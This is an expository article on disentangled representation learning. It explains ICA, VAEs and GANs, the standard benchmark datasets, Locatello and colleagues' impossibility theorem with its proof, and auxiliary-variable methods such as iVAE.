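# Disentangling a data distribution: learning latent directions for independent factors of variation with VAEs and GANs

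## What it means to disentangle a data distribution

Disentanglement is the attempt to learn a compact description of data in which each number controls one property and leaves the others alone. In a picture, these properties might be an object's position, size or colour, or the direction of the light. Researchers call them factors of variation, meaning features of the process that made the data, each of which can change while the others stay fixed. The numbers are called latent variables, or latents, because they are not observed directly in the data. Most research on disentanglement uses two kinds of neural network, the variational autoencoder (VAE) and the generative adversarial network (GAN).

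*dSprites* (Matthey, Higgins and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the idea with 737,280 black-and-white images, each 64 pixels on a side and showing a single white shape. A program drew each image from five settings: the shape (square, ellipse or heart), 6 scales, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Every combination occurs exactly once, so the total is 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32. Five numbers are therefore enough to specify all 4,096 pixels of an image.

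Suppose one network compresses each image to five numbers, called latents, and a second network redraws the image from them. With a disentangled code, raising the first latent from −2 to 2 moves a heart from left to right without changing its vertical position, size or tilt. With an entangled code, the same change might move the heart diagonally upwards, enlarge it and rotate it. The second network can redraw every image perfectly from either code, since both can hold the same information and differ only in how it is arranged across the latents.

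Researchers usually inspect disentanglement with a latent traversal, a row of images generated by changing one latent step by step while holding the rest fixed. *β-VAE* (Higgins, Matthey and colleagues, 2017) shows such rows for photographs of celebrities. In an ordinary VAE, the latent that turned the head also changed the person's expression and gender, and whether they wore glasses.

### Uncorrelated, independent, aligned

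Nobody can check from unlabelled images whether a latent follows a true factor, so training methods usually aim for a substitute that can be measured from the data. Two common substitutes are uncorrelated latents and independent latents. Latents are uncorrelated when their covariances are zero, meaning that they have no linear relationship. They are independent when their joint distribution is the product of the separate ones, $p(z_1,z_2)=p(z_1)\,p(z_2)$, so that knowing one gives no information about the other. Either property is easy to mistake for the real goal, alignment, which means that each latent follows one factor.

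Principal component analysis (PCA) delivers the weakest of these properties. It computes features $h = W^\top x + b$, where the columns of $W$ are the orthogonal directions of greatest variance in the data, and the resulting features are uncorrelated. Take two independent factors $s_1$ and $s_2$, each uniform between $-\sqrt3$ and $\sqrt3$ (which makes each variance 1), and suppose that only these mixtures are visible:

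$$x_1=\frac{s_1+s_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad x_2=\frac{s_1-s_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

The covariance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ is half the difference between the two variances, which is zero. PCA therefore has no correlation left to remove, and because every direction has the same variance, it can't single out one pair of axes. Yet $x_1$ and $x_2$ depend on each other. The mixing has turned the square of possible values into a diamond, $|x_1|+|x_2|\le\sqrt6$, so when $x_1$ reaches its maximum of about 2.45, $x_2$ can only be 0.

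Independent component analysis (ICA) uses that leftover dependence. Linear ICA assumes that the data are $x=As$, with independent sources $s$ and an unknown invertible matrix $A$, and looks for the unmixing that makes the outputs independent. One way to find it is to use kurtosis, because mixtures are closer to a normal distribution than their sources are. Excess kurtosis, which for a variable $y$ of mean 0 and variance 1 is $\mathbb{E}[y^4]-3$, equals 0 for a normal distribution and −1.2 for a uniform one. For the combination $y=s_1\cos\theta+s_2\sin\theta$ of two uniform sources, it is $-1.2(\cos^4\theta+\sin^4\theta)$, which is −0.6 at 45 degrees, the angle of the mixtures, and −1.2 at 0 and 90 degrees. Rotating the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible recovers the original factors, apart from their order and sign.

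The trick fails when both sources are Gaussian. Their excess kurtosis is zero at every angle. Their joint density, proportional to $e^{-(s_1^2+s_2^2)/2}$, depends only on the distance from the origin, so every rotation of the axes yields another independent pair. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that linear ICA is identifiable when at most one source is Gaussian. Identifiable means recoverable from the distribution of the observed data, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) call this result a milestone for classical factor analysis.

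Images are not linear mixtures of their factors. The average of an image with a heart on the left and one with a heart on the right shows two faint hearts, not one heart in the middle. When the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is no longer enough to identify the true factors. For example, if the two dSprites positions are treated as continuous and uniform between 0 and 1, the inverse of the normal distribution function converts them to standard normal variables $u$ and $v$. The variables $a=(u+v)/\sqrt2$ and $b=(u-v)/\sqrt2$ are also independent standard normals, and together they determine the position exactly. But raising $a$ from 0 to 1 with $b$ at 0 moves the shape from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.76, 0.76), which changes both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, which are assumptions that favour some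 solutions over others that fit equally well.

Alignment does not require independence either. If large shapes in a dataset tended to sit low in the frame, latents that accurately tracked size and vertical position would be dependent, because the factors themselves are. Łazęcka (2026) proves in *The Trade-off Between Covariate Dependence and Latent Structure in Representation Learning* that forcing the latents to be independent in such cases makes them match the observed properties less well.

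### Two definitions

Most of the literature uses an informal definition, which the β-VAE paper credits to *Representation Learning* (Bengio, Courville and Vincent, 2012). A representation is disentangled if each latent is sensitive to changes in one factor and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. If $r_j$ is the $j$-th latent and $s_k$ the $k$-th factor, then for each $j$ the derivative $\partial r_j/\partial s_k$ should be close to zero for all $k$ but one.

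Bengio and colleagues distinguish disentangling from invariance, an older aim of pattern recognition. An invariant feature discards whatever does not matter for the task, as when a face recogniser ignores the angle of the head. That works if the task is known. When the same features will serve many tasks, nobody can say in advance which factors will be irrelevant, so they recommend separating as many factors as possible and discarding as little information as is practical. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) argues that disentangling helps later learning because a simple transformation of the representation, ideally one that uses only a few of its elements, should be enough to recover a factor.

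The informal definition leaves open what counts as a factor, and whether one factor may occupy several latents. Higgins, Amos and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations*, answer with symmetry groups. A group here is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all horizontal shifts of an object. Suppose the transformations of the world form a group $G$ that splits into independent parts, $G=G_1\times\dots\times G_n$, and let $f$ be the map from states of the world to latent vectors. The representation is disentangled with respect to that split if

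$$f(g\cdot w)=g\cdot f(w)\quad\text{for every transformation } g \text{ and state } w,$$

and if the latent space divides into subspaces $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ such that $G_i$ changes $Z_i$ and nothing else.

Their example is an object on a grid of $N$ by $N$ cells whose edges wrap around, with a colour that steps through a circle of $N$ hues. Let $\omega=e^{2\pi i/N}$; multiplying a complex number by $\omega$ turns it through one $N$-th of a full circle. The map

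$$f(x,y,c)=(\omega^x,\;\omega^y,\;\omega^c)$$

meets the definition. A step to the right multiplies the first coordinate by $\omega$ and leaves the other two alone. Each complex coordinate is a pair of real numbers, so every factor here takes up two latents, and for a cyclic factor this makes sense: a single real axis has to tear the circle somewhere. When the authors trained an existing VAE variant on such a world, it learned roughly separate axes for the two positions and the colour, but it lost the wrap-around.

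Under this definition, no representation can disentangle a three-dimensional object's rotations about the x, y and z axes. Rotating the object by 90 degrees about one axis and then another gives a different result from doing so in the opposite order, so the rotation group does not split into three independent parts. A representation can still separate rotation as a whole from colour.

The definition does not specify how to split the group. The grid world's group may also divide into parts that mix position with colour, and Higgins and colleagues assume that someone has already picked a natural division. They suggest that an agent could discover one by acting on the world. A follow-up paper, *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019), argues that such interaction is necessary.

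The survey *Disentangled Representation Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) treats the intuitive and group-theoretic definitions as the two established ones. A newer proposal, *Mechanistic Independence* (2025), defines disentanglement by how factors act on the observations rather than by statistical independence. Its "Type D" condition requires that no pixel depend on two factors. dSprites violates this condition because position and scale alter the same pixels, but other conditions in the same family are meant for factors that overlap. In practice, most work uses the intuitive definition, usually in the strict form of one latent per factor.

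### Measuring information and dependence

The training objectives in this field combine a few quantities from information theory. Entropy measures the uncertainty in a variable:

$$H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

The unit of entropy is the bit for base-2 logarithms and the nat for natural logarithms. The shape in a random dSprites image has an entropy of $\log_2 3\approx1.58$ bits, and each position coordinate has 5 bits. The five factors are independent, so their joint entropy is the sum of their separate entropies, 19.49 bits.

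The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution $q$ is from another distribution $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\!\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{p(z)}\right].$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ and $p$ are equal. Swapping them generally changes its value, so it is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty about one variable from knowing another, and it is also a KL divergence:

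$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x,y)\,\|\,p(x)p(y)\big).$$

Total correlation extends the idea to any number of variables:

$$TC(z)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big)=\sum_j H(z_j)-H(z).$$

Total correlation is zero only when all coordinates are independent. Despite its name, it measures dependence that correlation misses. The coordinates of the diamond above have zero correlation, but their total correlation is $1-\ln2\approx0.31$ nats. For the entangled pair $a$ and $b$, total correlation is zero, so a penalty on it alone cannot distinguish that pair from $u$ and $v$.

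### From factorial codes to deep generative models

The hope that independent components would make good descriptions predates deep learning. The neuroscientist Horace Barlow argued that the brain recodes its sensory input to remove redundancy, ideally producing a factorial code, which is a lossless code with statistically independent components. In 1989 Barlow and two colleagues proposed searching for such codes by minimising the sum of the entropies of the individual components. Total correlation is this sum minus the joint entropy, $\sum_j H(z_j) - H(z)$. If the code is lossless, $H(z)$ is fixed, so lowering the sum lowers the total correlation by the same amount.

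In 1992, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed predictability minimisation, a method for training a neural network to produce a code whose units are statistically independent. Each unit has its own predictor, a small network trained to predict that unit's value from all the other units. The predictor is adjusted to reduce its error and the code unit is adjusted to increase it, while a further requirement keeps the code informative about the input. If the units are binary and no predictor can do better than guess its unit's average value, the units are independent. GANs, introduced two decades later, also train two networks with opposite objectives.

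Higgins and colleagues trace the idea of one feature per factor back at least to Schmidhuber's paper, though the word "disentangling" came into use much later. They report that most early systems needed prior knowledge of the factors, and that the purely unsupervised ones rarely scaled beyond toy data. In their account, this changed with InfoGAN in 2016 and β-VAE in 2017. InfoGAN adds a term to the GAN's objective, while β-VAE gives more weight to a term already in the VAE's objective.

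### The variational autoencoder

Diederik Kingma and Max Welling published the VAE in 2014, and Danilo Rezende and colleagues arrived at the same method independently. The VAE assumes that each image is generated in two steps. The first step draws a latent vector $z$ from a prior $p(z)$, the distribution of the latents before any data point is seen, usually a standard normal with independent coordinates, $\mathcal N(0,I)$. The second draws the image $x$ from $p_\theta(x\mid z)$, whose parameters come from a neural network called the decoder. For black-and-white images, the decoder typically outputs the probability that each pixel is white.

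Running the story backwards means computing the posterior, the distribution of $z$ given an image:

$$p_\theta(z\mid x)=\frac{p_\theta(x\mid z)\,p(z)}{\int p_\theta(x\mid z')\,p(z')\,dz'}.$$

The integral over the whole latent space is intractable when the decoder is a neural network, so a second network, the encoder, approximates the posterior with $q_\phi(z\mid x)$. The encoder takes an image and outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each latent, which define a normal distribution with independent coordinates.

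Training maximises the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

$$\mathcal L(\theta,\phi;x)=\mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(z\mid x)}\big[\log p_\theta(x\mid z)\big]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second charges for every departure from the prior. The name comes from the identity

$$\log p_\theta(x)=\mathcal L(\theta,\phi;x)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q_\phi(z\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(z\mid x)\big).$$

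Since the last term cannot be negative, $\mathcal L$ never exceeds the log-probability of the data, and the two are equal when the encoder matches the true posterior.

For normal distributions, the KL penalty has a closed form, $\tfrac12\sum_j(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2)$. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 for a given image adds 0.82 nats to that image's penalty. A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image adds no penalty, but it also carries no information about the image.

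One technical obstacle remains. The reconstruction term needs a random sample of $z$, and training by gradients needs to know how the loss changes when the encoder's outputs change. The reparameterisation trick moves the randomness out of the way by writing

$$z=\mu_\phi(x)+\sigma_\phi(x)\odot\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,I),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. For a given $\varepsilon$, the latent is now an ordinary differentiable function of the encoder's outputs.

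Averaging the encoder's distributions over all the data gives the aggregated posterior, $q_\phi(z)=\mathbb{E}_{p(x)}[q_\phi(z\mid x)]$. Several VAE variants push this distribution towards independent coordinates. But users normally take the mean $\mu_\phi(x)$ as the representation rather than a sample. Locatello and colleagues found that, for most of the methods they trained, the coordinates of the samples were uncorrelated but those of the means were still correlated.

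### The generative adversarial network

A GAN, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, keeps the prior and the network that draws images but replaces the likelihood with a contest. The generator $G$ maps a latent vector to an image. The discriminator $D$ receives an image and outputs the probability that it came from the real data. The two networks train on the same quantity in opposite directions:

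$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z)}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

For a fixed generator whose images have distribution $p_G$, the best discriminator is $D(x)=p_{\text{data}}(x)/(p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_G(x))$. If $p_G=p_{\text{data}}$, then $D(x)$ is one half everywhere and the objective equals $-2\ln2\approx-1.39$.

A GAN's training objective doesn't constrain individual latent variables, so the generator may use the axes of its input in any way that produces convincing pictures. A plain GAN also has no encoder to map a given photograph directly to a latent vector.

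### The standard test sets

Testing whether a latent follows a factor requires images whose factor values are known. Five datasets besides dSprites recur in the literature, and all but CelebA come with these values.

Cars3D consists of computer renderings of cars. galilai-group's *Source code for stable_datasets.images.cars3d* lists 183 car types seen from 24 directions and 4 heights. For *THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, Huang and LeCun (2005) photographed 50 toys under controlled lighting with a pair of cameras. For *3D Shapes Dataset*, which most papers call Shapes3D, Burgess and Kim (2018) rendered a single object in a coloured room.

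*On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) introduced MPI3D, a set of photographs of a robotic arm carrying 3D-printed objects in a closed cage with three cameras. The photographs cover every combination of seven factors. The dataset also includes two renderings of the same scenes, one realistic and one crude, so that researchers can compare how a method performs on real and simulated versions of the same pictures.

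CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs with 10,177 identities and 40 yes-or-no attributes for each image, according to TensorFlow's catalogue. The attributes are descriptions that people added afterwards, and nobody knows the full list of factors that produced the photographs, so researchers mostly judge results on CelebA by eye.

| Data set | Factors, with number of values | Images | Pixels |
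|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape 3, scale 6, orientation 40, x position 32, y position 32 | 737,280 | 64 × 64 |
| Cars3D | car type 183, azimuth 24, elevation 4 | 17,568 | 128 × 128 |
| SmallNORB | category 5, toy within category 10, elevation 9, azimuth 18, lighting 6 | 48,600 pairs | 96 × 96 |
| Shapes3D | floor hue 10, wall hue 10, object hue 10, scale 8, shape 4, orientation 15 | 480,000 | 64 × 64 |
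| MPI3D | object colour 6, shape 6, size 2, camera height 3, background colour 3, two arm joints 40 each | 1,036,800 in each of three versions | up to 512 × 512 |
| CelebA | no record of the factors | 202,599 | 178 × 218 |

Experimenters commonly shrink all of these to 64 × 64 pixels before training. More importantly, each of the five sets with known factors contains every combination of its factors equally often, so the factors are independent by construction. This suits any method that looks for independent latents, but the factors in real photographs are seldom independent.

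## Why unlabelled data alone cannot settle the axes

In the standard test sets the factors are independent by construction, but a network can find independent latents that reconstruct every image and still not recover those factors. Comon's theorem rules this out for linear mixtures of non-Gaussian factors, but it can happen when the mixture is nonlinear, as statisticians knew long before VAEs.

### Independent components are easy to manufacture

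Nonlinear ICA assumes that the data are $x=f(s)$, where the sources $s$ are independent and $f$ is an unknown smooth, invertible function. In 1999 Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen proved that, without further restrictions on $f$, the problem always has infinitely many solutions, which can differ from the true sources by more than order and scale. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen notes that the result requires data with no temporal structure, a condition that shuffled photographs meet but video frames do not.

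The construction behind the proof is short. Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, trace it to the French statistician Georges Darmois. Take any two continuous variables $x_1$ and $x_2$, however strongly they depend on each other, and define a new variable from the conditional distribution function:

$$z=g(x_1,x_2),\qquad g(\xi_1,\xi_2)=P(x_2<\xi_2\mid x_1=\xi_1).$$

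Here $z$ is the rank of $x_2$ among the values that can occur with the given $x_1$. A rank of 0.75 means that $x_2$ is larger than three quarters of them. For each value of $x_1$, the ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $z$ is independent of $x_1$. No information is lost, because $x_1$ and $z$ together determine $x_2$.

The diamond from the PCA example shows how this defeats the search for the true factors. There, linear ICA could recover the uniform factors $s_1$ and $s_2$ from their mixtures $x_1$ and $x_2$. For a given $x_1$, the other mixture is uniform between $-(\sqrt6-|x_1|)$ and $\sqrt6-|x_1|$, which makes its rank

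$$z=\frac12+\frac{x_2}{2(\sqrt6-|x_1|)}.$$

When $x_1=0$, an $x_2$ value of 0.5 has rank $z=0.60$ among points with that $x_1$. When $x_1=1.45$, the diamond is narrower and the same value has rank $z=0.75$. This rank is independent of $x_1$, yet $x_1$ is an equal blend of the factors $s_1$ and $s_2$. A method that allows nonlinear unmixing and tests only for independence therefore gives no basis for preferring $(s_1,s_2)$ to $(x_1,z)$.

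Knowing the shape of the factors' distributions would not help. The true factors are uniform and $x_1$ has a triangular distribution, but stretching the $x_1$ axis suitably makes it uniform without creating any dependence on $z$. As Hyvärinen and colleagues point out, it is always possible to match the distributions of the original components exactly without recovering the components. Non-Gaussianity therefore does not solve the problem here, as it does in linear ICA.

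The same construction can start from any smooth, non-constant function of the data, not only $x_1$, and produce a second component independent of it. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, if independence is the only criterion, any observed variable could be considered an independent component. In a greyscale photograph, the brightness of one pixel would qualify.

VAEs and GANs usually make the problem worse, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note, because their standard normal prior brings back the rotations that make linear ICA fail. Suppose the first layer of a decoder multiplies the latent vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$. If we replace $z$ with $Az$, where $A$ is any rotation, and $W$ with $WA^\top$, the decoder produces exactly the same images because $A^\top A=I$. The new latents are also independent standard normals, even though the rotation can entangle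 the code.

### Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues

Darmois's recipe shows that there are many sets of independent components, but it does not guarantee that they heavily mix the true factors. Starting from $s_1$, for example, would recover the true factors. Locatello and colleagues proved a version for disentanglement in which every new latent depends on every old one.

Let $z$ have $d>1$ coordinates and a density that factorises, $p(z)=\prod_i p(z_i)$. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$, from the set of possible values of $z$ onto itself, with two properties:

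$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}\neq0\ \text{ for all } i,j \text{ and almost every } u,\qquad P(f(z)\le u)=P(z\le u)\ \text{ for all } u.$$

The first property means that changing any one coordinate of $z$ changes every coordinate of $f(z)$; "almost every" means that any exceptions together have zero volume. The second property means that $f(z)$ has the same joint distribution as $z$, so its coordinates are also independent.

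Images enter through the decoder. Suppose that the true process draws $z$ from the prior and then an image from $p(x\mid z)$. Let $\hat z=f(z)$, and build a second decoder that first undoes $f$ and then does what the original did, $\hat p(x\mid\hat z)=p(x\mid f^{-1}(\hat z))$. The two models give every image the same probability:

$$\int p(x\mid z)\,p(z)\,dz=\int \hat p(x\mid\hat z)\,p(\hat z)\,d\hat z.$$

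If any unsupervised method finds a representation $r(x)$ that is perfectly disentangled with respect to $z$, the same representation is completely entangled with respect to $\hat z$. The method uses only the images, which are equally likely under both models, so it cannot distinguish between the two sets of latents, and any representation it returns is entangled with respect to at least one of them.

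### The proof

The proof constructs $f$ explicitly. In it, $F_i$ is the cumulative distribution function of $z_i$, which gives the probability that $z_i$ is at or below a given value, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal.

1. Apply $F_i$ to each latent separately. A continuous variable put through its own distribution function becomes uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Apply $\Phi^{-1}$ to each result. This turns the uniform variables into independent standard normals, $n_i=\Phi^{-1}(F_i(z_i))$.
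3. Multiply the vector $n$ by an orthogonal matrix $A$ that has no zero entry, giving $m=An$. The covariance of $m$ is $AA^\top=I$, and for jointly normal variables zero covariance means independence, so the coordinates of $m$ are again independent standard normals.
4. Go back the way you came, one coordinate at a time, with $\hat z_i=F_i^{-1}(\Phi(m_i))$. Each new latent now has the distribution of the corresponding old one.

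Put together, the map is

$$f_i(u)=F_i^{-1}\Big(\Phi\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,\Phi^{-1}(F_j(u_j))\Big)\Big).$$

Only the third step mixes coordinates. The others stretch or squeeze each axis on its own, which can neither create nor remove dependence. The chain rule confirms that the mixing survives the trip back. If $p_i$ is the density of $z_i$ and $\varphi$ the standard normal density, then

$$\frac{\partial f_i(u)}{\partial u_j}=A_{ij}\cdot\frac{p_j(u_j)}{\varphi(n_j)}\cdot\frac{\varphi(m_i)}{p_i(f_i(u))}.$$

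The two fractions are positive almost everywhere, so the derivative is zero only if $A_{ij}$ is.

It remains to find a suitable $A$ in every dimension. Locatello and colleagues use a Householder matrix, $A=I-2vv^\top$, which reflects space in the plane perpendicular to a vector $v$ of length 1. Any such matrix is orthogonal, because

$$A^\top A=I-4vv^\top+4v(v^\top v)v^\top=I.$$

They choose a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.5 and set $v_1=\sqrt\alpha$ and every other $v_i=\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/(d-1)}$. The diagonal entries of $A$ are then $1-2v_i^2$, which is never zero because no $v_i^2$ equals one half. The off-diagonal entries are $-2v_iv_j$. (The paper prints $-v_iv_j$, a harmless slip, since neither expression is zero.) With three latents and $\alpha=1/3$, for example, all three entries of $v$ are equal and

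$$A=\frac13\begin{pmatrix}1&-2&-2\\-2&1&-2\\-2&-2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each $\alpha$ gives a different matrix and hence a different $f$, so there are infinitely many choices of $f$. The argument also works for any other orthogonal matrix with no zero entries, including an ordinary rotation.

### Two uniform latents, turned by 45 degrees

The earlier example with the two dSprites positions stopped at the third step, with latents that were independent but normal. The fourth step makes them uniform again, like the positions themselves. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the two positions. With

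$$A=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

the map sends four sample points to these places:

| Old latents $(z_1,z_2)$ | As normals | After rotation | New latents $(\hat z_1,\hat z_2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0.9, 0.5) | (1.28, 0) | (0.91, 0.91) | (0.82, 0.82) |
| (0.5, 0.9) | (0, 1.28) | (−0.91, 0.91) | (0.18, 0.82) |
| (0.9, 0.9) | (1.28, 1.28) | (0, 1.81) | (0.50, 0.97) |

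If the first latent changes from 0.5 to 0.9 while the second stays at 0.5, both new latents change from 0.5 to about 0.82. At the centre of the square, all four derivatives of $f$ have size 0.71, but under the informal definition of disentanglement, only one derivative per latent should be sizeable. The new latents are still independent and uniform.

A human viewer would notice the diagonal movement in a latent traversal, but only by knowing that horizontal and vertical position are the wanted factors, and the images do not contain that information.

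In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the original paper, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues remark that their result is very intuitive for Gaussian latents and also holds for uniform ones. Even the sides and corners of a uniform square, which a round Gaussian cloud lacks, do not reveal the axes, because a nonlinear map can produce new latents that also fill a perfect square.

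In the theorem, $z$ and $f(z)$ are "completely entangled" if no derivative of $f$ is zero, even if some derivatives are small. A rotation by one degree meets this definition, although it would leave the latents close enough to aligned for most purposes. The theorem matters because the same family also contains the rotation by 45 degrees, and the distribution of the images gives no reason to prefer a small angle to a large one.

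### What the theorem rules out

The theorem shows that no method that uses only unlabelled images can be guaranteed to find the factors for every generative model with independent latents. More data would not change this, because even an infinite sample reveals only the distribution of the images, which is the same for all the competing models. With labels, some simple methods do converge on the best possible predictions as examples accumulate. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of nearest-neighbour classification, which labels an image by a vote among the most similar labelled ones.

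Both $z$ and $\hat z$ have independent coordinates, so a VAE variant cannot favour one over the other just by pushing the aggregated posterior towards independence. If such a model does end up with one latent per factor, something else in the network, the objective or the data must have favoured those axes.

The theorem compares two distributions and doesn't predict what a particular network will learn from a particular dataset, so it doesn't show that unsupervised disentanglement fails in practice. A training procedure might reliably arrive at $z$ and never at $f(z)$, a possibility the commentary leaves open. The theorem also doesn't imply that an entangled code loses information, since $f$ is one-to-one.

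Two technical limits are worth knowing. The proof covers only factorised priors, though the authors expect a similar result for dependent factors. It also requires latents with a density, whereas the factors in dSprites take a finite number of values. For those a simpler argument is available. Number the 32 horizontal and 32 vertical positions from 0 to 31, call them $x$ and $y$, and replace them with

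$$a=x+y,\qquad b=x+2y,$$

starting again from 0 whenever a sum reaches 32. Every pair $(a,b)$ then corresponds to exactly one pair $(x,y)$. All 1,024 pairs are equally likely, so $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform, and a step in either position changes both of them.

### Is the theorem obvious, or beside the point?

One complaint is that the theorem is not new, which Locatello and colleagues partly concede. They call the substance of the result "perhaps unsurprising", acknowledge similar findings in nonlinear ICA, and note that readers who know the causality literature will recognise the argument that many different processes can produce the same observations. They claim novelty for the explicit construction of two latent spaces that are completely entangled with each other, but Hyvärinen and colleagues describe even that as a slight variation on Darmois's construction. The theorem's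 mathematical novelty is therefore modest, and its value lies in its application to methods whose stated aim was to find the factors without supervision.

A more serious objection is that real images do not come from arbitrary generative models. Objects have edges, move smoothly and keep their colour when they turn, and a well-designed network might use such regularities to rule out some wrong codes, but not all of them. In the scrambled dSprites code, raising $a$ step by step while $b$ stays fixed makes the shape jump repeatedly from one edge of the frame to the opposite one. A network biased towards smooth changes would avoid this code. But that bias would not rule out the 45-degree rotation, which moves the shape smoothly along a diagonal and is as simple as the correct code.

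"Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations" acknowledges that real data may have exploitable structure, but argues that disentangling the factors still requires inductive biases in both the model and the data. The model needs a bias so that training settles on a particular set of solutions among the many that fit equally well, and the data need a matching bias so that those solutions are the true factors.

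A bias in the model is not enough. Suppose two laboratories each place a white heart on a large black canvas. The first draws the heart's horizontal and vertical offsets from independent standard normals, and the second does the same for offsets along the two diagonals. Both produce pictures with the same distribution, because rotating the joint distribution of the offsets leaves it unchanged. A network whose architecture favours horizontal and vertical axes will disentangle the first laboratory's factors and entangle the second's, and no adjustment based on the pictures alone can make it right for both.

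Restricting the generative model can remove the ambiguity altogether. For instance, Wu (2026) proves an identifiability result without labels in *Beyond ICA* for piecewise linear decoders whose latents follow a mixture of Gaussians. Such results are compatible with the theorem because they apply only to restricted models. Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models to test whether the VAE variants already have biases that suit common image data.

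## Choosing the assumption or supervision that fixes the axes

There are two ways around the impossibility theorem. One is to collect more than single images, so that models that fit the images equally well may still differ in how well they fit the rest of the data. The other is to restrict the decoder or the prior to rule out the alternative models. This avoids the effort of gathering extra data, but the restriction may be false, and we can seldom tell that from the images.

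A white square that moves from side to side and grows is enough to test each option. The wanted factors are the position of its centre, $p$, and half its side length, $r$. Another code uses the left edge, $a=p-r$, and the right edge, $b=p+r$. The edges determine every image just as well, and apart from scale they are the centre and half-side rotated by 45 degrees. An assumption helps here only if it rules out the edge code.

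### A recorded variable, such as time or class

Photographs often come with a date, a class label or a note of the place. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, use such an auxiliary variable, $u$, to make a VAE identifiable. Their model, iVAE, replaces the single prior with one that depends on $u$:

$$p(z\mid u)=\prod_i\frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)}\exp\Big[\sum_{j=1}^{k}T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big].$$

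The product means that the latents are independent for any given $u$. The functions $T_{ij}$ and $Q_i$ stay the same throughout, the weights $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ change with $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to 1. A normal latent has $k=2$, with $T=(z,z^2)$ and weights $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$. Training maximises the usual ELBO with this prior in place of the old one and an encoder that also receives $u$:

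$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x,u)}[\log p(x\mid z)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x,u)\,\|\,p(z\mid u)\big).$$

Suppose the pictures of the square come from several sessions, and $u$ is the session number. In the first session, the centre $p$ and half-side $r$ vary independently and normally around their averages, each with variance 1. The covariance of the two edges is the variance of $p$ minus the variance of $r$, which is zero here, so the edges are also independent and fit this session as well as $p$ and $r$ do. In the second session, the variance of $p$ rises to 4. The edges then have a correlation of $(4-1)/(4+1)=0.6$, which is inconsistent with the conditional prior, while $p$ and $r$ are still independent.

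Two sessions are enough to rule out this one rival. To rule out all the nonlinear ones, the theorem requires $nk+1$ values of $u$, where $n$ is the number of latents, and the $nk$ differences $\lambda(u_l)-\lambda(u_0)$ must be linearly independent. Two normal latents with changing means and variances therefore need five sessions. Even five would not be enough if every session multiplied both variances by the same number, because the edges would stay uncorrelated.

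When the condition holds and the decoder never maps two latent vectors to the same image, iVAE recovers the functions $T_{ij}(z_i)$ up to a linear map. With $k\ge2$ and some smoothness, the linear map reduces to a reordering, and each latent matches one factor up to a possibly nonlinear rescaling. Normal latents are an exception when only their means change. For example, if the sessions differ only in the square's average position and size, the edges remain independent in each session.

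In simulations, Khemakhem and colleagues used a neural network to mix five sources whose distributions differed across 40 segments of 1,000 samples each. They matched each source with its most correlated latent and averaged the correlations. iVAE scored above 0.95, while a plain VAE, β-VAE and β-TCVAE (a variant that penalises total correlation) failed to recover the sources. The simulated data were constructed to meet the theorem's conditions.

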